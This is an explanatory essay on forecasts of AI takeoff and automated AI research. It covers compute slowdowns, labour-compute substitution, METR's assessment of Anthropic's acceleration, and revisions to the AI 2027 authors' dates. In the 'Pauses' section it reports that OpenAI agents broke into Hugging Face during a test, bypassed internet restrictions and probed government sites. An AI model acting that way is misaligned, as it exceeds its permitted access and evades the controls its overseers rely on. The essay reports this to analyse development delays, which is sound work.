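Kwa's simplified model gives an independent check on β. It leaves out time horizons and research taste, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. That date is most sensitive to β and to how much more capable AI has to become to automate a given share of the work. Even a β of 0.9 pushes the date only to 2034, because computing power and AI labour are still growing fast.

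A late AC also suggests a slower takeoff, because some of the inputs that delay AC also lengthen takeoff. The forecasters also assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it will tend to improve quickly at research taste. Among the December simulations that reached SC in 2027, 35% had a b below the April 2025 value, compared with 17% of all simulations. If SC doesn't arrive in 2027, a forecaster should therefore expect a slightly slower takeoff. For example, if a tenth of the simulations had reached SC in 2027, ruling them out would lower the share with a b below the April 2025 value from 17% to 15%.

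Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation runs in this direction. If AC takes many years, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to achieve AC may use that power inefficiently. AI could then improve extremely quickly just by making those methods more efficient.

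## What else could enlarge or shrink a delay?

AI capability hardly affects when chips, research staff and human-written training data become available, at least at first. An AI company that reaches a milestone late will therefore have a different supply of all three than if it had been on time. It may have more chips, but its chip supply may also be growing more slowly.

### Slower growth in chips and staff

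Slower growth in compute and staff moved the AI Futures Project's 65% forecast for takeoff from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. The project first matched the AI Futures Model to the earlier dates with the slowdown switched off, then switched it back on. This doesn't count the same delay twice, because compute was mostly on pace in 2025 and the slowdown is still to come.

The adjustment is larger for later milestones. An author at the AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the group projects slower growth in compute and staff in later years, so a forecast that moves later also becomes more spread out.

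Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how large such delays could be. In their equations, time horizons depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × X^λ

β, as in the AI Futures Model, measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ measures how much extra computing power for experiments helps. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, so both training and algorithms end up depending on the growth of compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the equations imply that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

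They then used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On this projection, an AI with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% time horizon of the same length, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon and so has more growth left when the slowdown begins. The slowdown also lengthens any other setback that pushes a milestone past 2028, as in the earlier toy example, where a three-month setback became six months.

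Seven years is probably too long for a world like AI 2027, because the equations assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so AIs doing research can't speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. They tested the link between compute and time horizons on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found roughly the same straight-line relationship in both on logarithmic scales. The relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

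#### When will growth slow?

Present plans suggest that a sharp slowdown before 2028 is unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and its site-by-site analysis of the trend runs through 2028. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that investment, energy and chip supply can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It says the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as a change in investor sentiment.

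Growth in training compute could slow before data centre construction does. Training compute has grown partly because companies train for longer, and according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs of more than a year are unlikely. The computing power of the hardware used for frontier training grows about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.3 times for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can't grow much faster than that for long. Companies also need the same chips to serve customers, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

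On the other hand, the AI Futures Model's compute inputs may be too low. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, said that nobody had updated them since December 2025 and that he now expected more investment than he had then. The scenario needs a lot of compute, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the leading company using about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027.

The date of the slowdown matters most if the pace is low. At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives in May 2029, so a slowdown in 2028 would affect much of takeoff. At 90%, takeoff ends in March 2028, and the same slowdown would have little effect.

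A data shortage could cause a similar problem at about the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. AI research is less vulnerable because AI agents can learn from testing their own attempts. Biology depends more on slow real-world feedback, so a data shortage might delay superintelligence more than it delays automated coding.

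### Late software, more chips

If automated coding arrives a year late because the software isn't good enough, but chips arrive on schedule, the takeoff that follows should be faster. The company will have an extra year's worth of chips when it automates its coding. It will also have reached that capability with less efficient software than it would have needed a year earlier, so it will have more easy improvements left to find.

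One of the AI Futures Model's developers made a calculation that helps estimate how much faster. He cut a company's compute for training, experiments and AI researchers to a tenth, and takeoff took about six times as long in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The approximate formula is

slowdown = M^(1/(1 + β)) × 10^(β/(1 + β))

where M is how many times smaller research effort becomes because of the cut. With the December value of β, 0.315, and a fivefold fall in research effort, the slowdown is about 5.9. It is smaller than the cut because computing power for experiments has diminishing returns in the model, so a tenth of it still supports about a fifth of the research effort.

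By the same relationship, more compute would speed up takeoff. If the company's compute grows by a factor of 2.3 in a year, like the world's stock of Nvidia chips, a takeoff that starts a year later is about 1.9 times as fast. The scenario's nine-month takeoff then lasts less than five months, so a twelve-month delay to automated coding delays superintelligence by just under eight months. A six-month delay to automated coding delays superintelligence by three and a half months. These figures are rough, but a company could plausibly make up a third of a delay without changing its methods.

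A delay leaves extra chips for takeoff only if the required level of capability was right and the software was slow to reach it. If automated coding turns out to require a more capable AI than expected, the company uses the additional chips to reach the higher requirement and has nothing extra for takeoff. The AI Futures Model gave a longer takeoff when its developers changed the time-horizon inputs to delay automated coding to around 2040, because those changes raised the requirement and compute was also growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo's suggestion that late takeoffs could be extremely fast applies more to a world where companies have plenty of chips but use them badly.

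### Can research labour replace compute?

AI can supply an enormous amount of research labour, but most ideas need to be tested on chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute is fixed, adding AI researchers can keep raising research output if σ is above 1, but output approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1.

As an illustration, suppose labour and compute contribute equally to research at first, and AI then makes labour 100 times as plentiful.

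| σ | Increase in research input from 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 0.87 | 6.7 times |
| 0 | none |

The highest and lowest values come from the same data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes.

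They then measured research compute by how many experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments cost more as models grow, so cheaper chips alone didn't let companies run more of them. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this version is right, millions of AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

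The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu applied one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The first estimate has a problem too. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely.

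The middle row corresponds roughly to the median setting in the AI Futures Model, where labour and compute are slight complements.

The same disagreement affects estimates of whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation, which depends on the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, better AI adds more than enough research labour to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

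*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a sceptical calculation in which compute makes up about two thirds of research input. Doubling AI labour alone then helps only a third as much as doubling both inputs, which divides the returns by three. Returns of 1.2 and 1.9 fall to 0.4 and 0.6, both below 1, so progress would slow down unless more chips arrived.

Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that complementary inputs would eventually stop a software-driven acceleration. It said nobody had a good estimate of how soon, though inputs often complement each other in other parts of the economy. A lot of progress could still happen before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated the period after AI automates research, with compute held constant.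 It estimated that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recently, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a major change of paradigm.

The size of a delay also depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at doing so. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments such as giving research teams different compute budgets at random, which would be more informative than further analysis of 27 observations. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency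 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left a full account of compute's roles to future research.

Which delays matter for AI 2027's dates depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If it can do so easily, a chip shortage lengthens takeoff only a little, because AI can make up for most of the shortage. If the two are strong complements, the supply of chips limits progress, and slower growth in computing power can delay superintelligence by years even when automated coding arrives nearly on time.

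### Time to train, and time to build

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model applied each software improvement to all the computing power a company had ever used for training. If researchers discovered a method twice as efficient, effective compute doubled immediately. But a company has to train a model with the new method first. The forecasters added this step in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff somewhat slower overall.

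The change can be written as

dE/dt = T × S

where E is effective compute, T is the rate at which the company uses computing power for training, and S is software efficiency. A better method increases the value of future training but doesn't improve training the company has already done. Suppose T × S normally grows twelvefold a year and S suddenly doubles. Effective compute now takes about two months to double, whereas in the old version it would have doubled at once.

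A single frontier training run can take three months or more, so three consecutive runs would fill the scenario's whole nine-month takeoff. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could avoid this by continuing to train the same model or by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability sooner, but they don't know how much either would help. Retraining also limits how much of an earlier delay a company can recover, because even many AI researchers can't make the current run finish immediately.

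Halstead made his own adjustment for unknown steps of this kind by requiring takeoff from an automated coder (AC) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. A simulated two-month takeoff would therefore have a 25% chance of being extended to six months.

He also shortened very long takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. For each simulation, he drew a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. An eight-year takeoff would have a 25% chance of shrinking to two years and a 25% chance of shrinking to five, so its average length would be 5.75 years. Both of his limits count from the date of AC, so by themselves they don't change a delay that has already happened.

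Lifland had made a similar correction in December 2025. The AI Futures Project reported that he raised the probability of getting from AC to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because of the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He raised the probability of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

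It makes sense that his two corrections differ, because companies can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Lifland thought a year might be enough for hardware automation to matter substantially, but it would help little in a takeoff lasting a few months. Hardware automation therefore mostly limits how long a delay can get. If a shortage of compute would otherwise stretch takeoff to ten years, AI that helps build chip factories could remove much of the shortage.

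### Pauses

A company can also delay its own work deliberately. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

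OpenAI went further in September and stopped other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

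How much these pauses delay later milestones depends on what stops. This example uses the retraining equation. Each year, software becomes five times as efficient and training hardware 2.4 times as powerful, so T × S grows twelvefold. AI help is otherwise constant. The table gives the remaining delay when effective compute reaches 2, 10 and 100 times its level at the start of a three-month pause.

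| What stops for three months | Delay at 2 times, in months | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.7 | 0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| Training, and AI help that made software improve 1.5 times as fast | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Training and all research | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Training, research and chip deliveries | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If only training stops, the company makes up most of the delay. Its researchers keep finding better methods and new chips keep arriving, so training after the pause is much more productive than the training it missed. By the same calculation, a two-week pause leaves a delay of only about a day and a half by the time effective compute has grown tenfold. The company could even gain by using its idle training chips for experiments.

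The September pause is closer to the second row, because researchers can't use the most capable models as agents during the pause and later training doesn't recover the research progress they lose. The loss is larger if AI is speeding up software progress by more than 1.5 times. The example also leaves out the help that better models would have given during and after the pause, so all the delays could be somewhat longer, especially close to takeoff. Researchers who need the results of a paused run may also have less useful work to do while they wait.

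A pause at one company also has a limited effect on when anyone first reaches a milestone. If the nearest rival is two months behind and keeps going, a six-month pause by the leader delays the milestone by at most two months. A pause by the whole industry, or a halt to chip deliveries, could cause a much longer delay.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave all of this out. In August 2026 its forecasters said that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Before then, their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, while some of them assumed there would be none. To predict when an automated coder will actually arrive, one has to add an allowance to their published dates for whatever part of each pause the company can't make up afterwards.

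## How much was AI speeding up AI research by late 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed study so far, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Earlier studies had suggested smaller effects. Many measured labour uplift, which has to be much larger than 2 before overall progress doubles.

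Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple way to convert one into the other. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. If labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, algorithms improve faster by the square root of the labour uplift. Algorithms account for about half of overall progress, so

research speed-up = (1 + √labour uplift) / 2

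A labour uplift of 4 makes algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes an uplift of 9.

### The trials with programmers

METR's first trial measured labour uplift and found that AI slowed people down. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools they used are now far out of date, so the trial mainly shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

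METR began a larger trial in August 2025. It had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its estimates of labour uplift, published in February 2026, ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, which would speed up overall progress by at most 5%. But METR called the data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it.

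That probably made the estimates too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI triples the developer's speed on five of them and doesn't help with the rest. If the developer keeps those five out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, the trial will show no uplift.

### What Anthropic's staff and code suggested

In April 2026 Anthropic asked its staff how much more productive AI made them. The geometric mean of their answers was a factor of 4. A few enormous answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. By the formula, a true labour uplift of 4 would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

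There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 4. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and it recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

Working faster also differs from producing more value. If AI helps someone make a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour, that task is six times as fast. But if they would never have bothered to make the chart by hand, the company gains very little. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey on AI use around March 2026.

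The amount of code gives a less subjective estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, if a line of code is still worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have raised researchers' labour uplift above 2. For example, if coding and the rest of the job contribute equally and only coding increases, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new lines are padding, the uplift is √4, or 2. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

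An uplift of 2 to 2.8 would speed up overall progress by only 20–35%. This is close to the 15–30% that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's own estimates of overall progress were higher. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, but that it had not seen a sustained doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

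### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time equaled that of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, and records of how much more efficient training had become. It also saw figures on code and AI use, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. About 15 staff members gave interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

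METR's main public measurement is of overall progress, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as would have taken two at its old rate.

Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a speed-up of about 2 after considering all the evidence, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval only covers noise in the scores, not the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

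METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so before the acceleration. METR thought that other causes had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes some of the evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration. Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would have been less likely to sustain it for a year.

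Staff mostly described AI as an assistant, though they saw early signs of it doing research by itself. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research work by August, under human supervision.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It wasn't confident in this result, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

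If METR is right about AI's role, research labour can replace computing power to some extent. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that extra labour does not help unless the company can also run more large experiments. Under that estimate, an AI-driven doubling of overall progress would be hard to explain unless compute for experiments had also started growing faster.

### Is the factor of two real?

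Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The full version had about 100 pages, and METR says the cuts removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other companies go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

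Outsiders can therefore test little except the index, and the index has several weaknesses.

The first is the baseline, since a factor of 1.9 can mean that Anthropic is fast now or that it used to be slow. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was partly catching up, the acceleration should fade once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

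Faster progress is also not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development, because progress has accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump in performance, and their performance also rose about two to three times as fast as that of other models.

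The philosopher Toby Ord thinks much of the rise could be a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a jump of this kind. Allowing for that, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4.

By a rough calculation, the jump would have to be about eight points, or about half a year of progress at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph as showing that scores have recently risen by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If about eight of the 29 points came from a jump, the remaining 21 are 1.4 times the old rate.

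A jump brings every later milestone in AI 2027 forward by about the same amount, just as a failed training run delays them all equally. A steeper trend instead makes up more lost time the longer it lasts.

Scores for public models alone fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. The evidence for a steeper trend comes from three newer, unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. With these included, METR's data count against a jump alone, according to dprkay, but fit a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

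Another weakness is that the index covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less. But the index can also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

Together, these objections make a 1.4x speedup about as plausible as a 2x speedup. AI was probably still speeding up research to some degree, since even the sceptical analyses find some acceleration.

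### Where this puts Anthropic on the scenario's calendar

METR compares Anthropic's pace of progress with the company's earlier pace, while AI 2027 gives the speed-up in algorithmic progress from AI help. The table converts METR's measure into AI 2027's, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms account for half of overall progress. The labour uplift comes from Cotra's square-root rule.

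| Overall acceleration | Research speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed | When AI 2027 has that algorithmic speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 | early 2026 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 | mid-2026 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 | around January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 | February or March 2027 |

In October 2026, Anthropic was eight or nine months behind the scenario at the low end of METR's range and four or five months ahead at the high end. The middle estimate puts it about three months ahead, less than the five months that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

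These figures may understate AI's contribution because they compare the current pace of Anthropic's researchers with their pace in 2024, while the scenario's multiplier compares it with the pace they would have now without AI. If discoveries have become harder to make since 2024, they would now be slower without AI than they were then, and the true multiplier would be larger than the one in the table.

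The labour uplift in the table is only what a company needs when the acceleration begins. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After allowing for this, Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's progress may now take a labour uplift of about 10. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day outside, which is worth much more than hiring nine more people per researcher.

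Anthropic staff reported something similar. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Cotra's estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on the square-root rule. If labour mattered less than experiment compute, doubling progress would require a much larger uplift, and an uplift of 12 would not be enough.

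### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI 2027's later dates can hold only if AI's help with research grows fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns. If it doesn't, Anthropic's doubled pace will gradually slow unless the company adds staff or chips faster than before.

The AI Futures Model's equation for software shows roughly how fast labour uplift must grow. Suppose software normally becomes five times as efficient each year, and AI makes it improve 2.6 times as fast, as in the third row of the table. After a year, software is about 13 times as efficient as it would have been without AI. With the December value of β, 0.315, further progress at the same rate takes 13^0.315, or about 2.25, times as much research effort. That requires about five times as much labour uplift under the square-root rule.

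So labour uplift has to double about every five months for progress to stay at twice its old pace. If uplift doubles faster, progress accelerates. A larger β makes the requirement harder to meet.

The available estimates of this growth are close to the threshold. In August, Kokotajlo thought the part of coding uplift that AI adds was doubling every five months. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April and 12 in October, which implies doubling about every four months, though the two surveys used different methods. If staff exaggerated more in October than in April, the true doubling time could easily be longer than five months.

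Others think the feedback is further from sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. Naam saw an even larger gap, estimating that month that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Both conclusions came out before METR's study, which is evidence that AI's help was already larger than many people thought. But the study doesn't refute them, because a company can double its pace with AI's help and still fail to sustain that pace.

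Cotra describes the opposite possibility. If progress keeps compounding, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two after that three months, and so on, the remaining time would add up to only twelve months:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12

This calculation assumes that every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed again. METR has observed one doubling at most, and some of that came from causes other than AI. A single doubling can't show whether another will follow, or whether it would take the same amount of progress. However, METR says it can't rule out much faster progress within six months.

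### Evidence since the study

Anthropic's official position changed quickly in late 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the safety measures it promises to take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This baseline is stricter than METR's because a slow period in 2024 can't lower it.

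Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up was less than 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

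In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. The filing isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic was probably drawing on much of the same data that METR had seen. A company selling shares also has a reason to make its progress sound fast. But crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive security measures, so it also had a reason to wait. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

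Later that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at publicly available models and concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The most detailed disagreement is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI on their own work and found that it could handle only much shorter tasks than suggested by benchmarks, which he argues favour tidy tasks. The length of real research task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's time-horizon trend would predict.

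Naam's findings and METR's could both be correct, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published anything as detailed. OpenAI may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is. Or AI may be speeding up research at both companies by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. METR's interviews fit the second explanation, since staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

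This kind of assistant can double the pace of progress, but the scenario's takeoff also requires AI to take over the long tasks. If the length of real tasks AI can complete grows as slowly as Naam found at OpenAI, a company could be ahead of the scenario on research speed-up in 2026 and still automate its coding later than the scenario predicts.

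## How have the authors' dates moved, and why?

The AI 2027 authors have revised their forecasts four times since April 2025. The first revision moved the forecast date for automated coding more than a year later, although events were only about three months behind the scenario. The next three moved the dates earlier. In November 2026 the authors said that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in their scenario.

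The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (AC) | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
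| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | 2027 | likely in 2027 |

In November the authors also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. AC is easier to reach than SC. SAR is harder than AC because an SAR also has to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human teams. Lifland's forecast of January 2030 for AC is therefore slightly more pessimistic than his forecast of 2030 for SC. The dates since August assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the AI Futures Project now specifies.

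There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters' 80% intervals for AC start within five months of each other but end up to 40 years apart. The interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, from January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

A small change in a forecaster's probabilities can move the median date a lot, because so much of the probability lies in the distant future. Halstead gave AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 60% chance by January 2030. If he lowered both probabilities by five percentage points, his median would be about six months later.

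### December 2025: a new model more than a slow year

In December 2025 the group replaced its April models with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the April models had, largely because the new model assumes less help from AI before that point. Slow progress in 2025 explained at most about seven months of the change.

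The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland's moved by about two years, from 2030 for SC to early 2032 for AC. He had never fully trusted the old model, whose median for SC was December 2028, and had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. His earlier forecast already included part of the December correction as a result. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had added the time, because 2030 then looked closer to the truth.

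Three months later, his median for SAR was 2027. An SAR can do all of a company's coding, so this forecast is earlier than the December 2028 date he had distrusted. If it proves right, the model will have been more accurate, despite a known error in its code, than the judgement used to overrule it. That would be partly luck, because the error exaggerated how much AI was helping with research, and AI may since have started to help more than anyone in the group expected.

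In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and in December his median for AC was late 2029. AGI comes after AC, so his forecast slipped by more than the difference between 2028 and late 2029.

### The "postponed" apocalypse

Around January 2026, several news reports treated the December forecast as the collapse of a firm prediction for 2027. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, said Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. It gave 2034 for superintelligence but didn't say whose median forecast that was. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) told Hungarian readers that the end of the world would have to be postponed.

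Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the scenario, also wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that American policy had been following a fantasy. He added that AGI wouldn't arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

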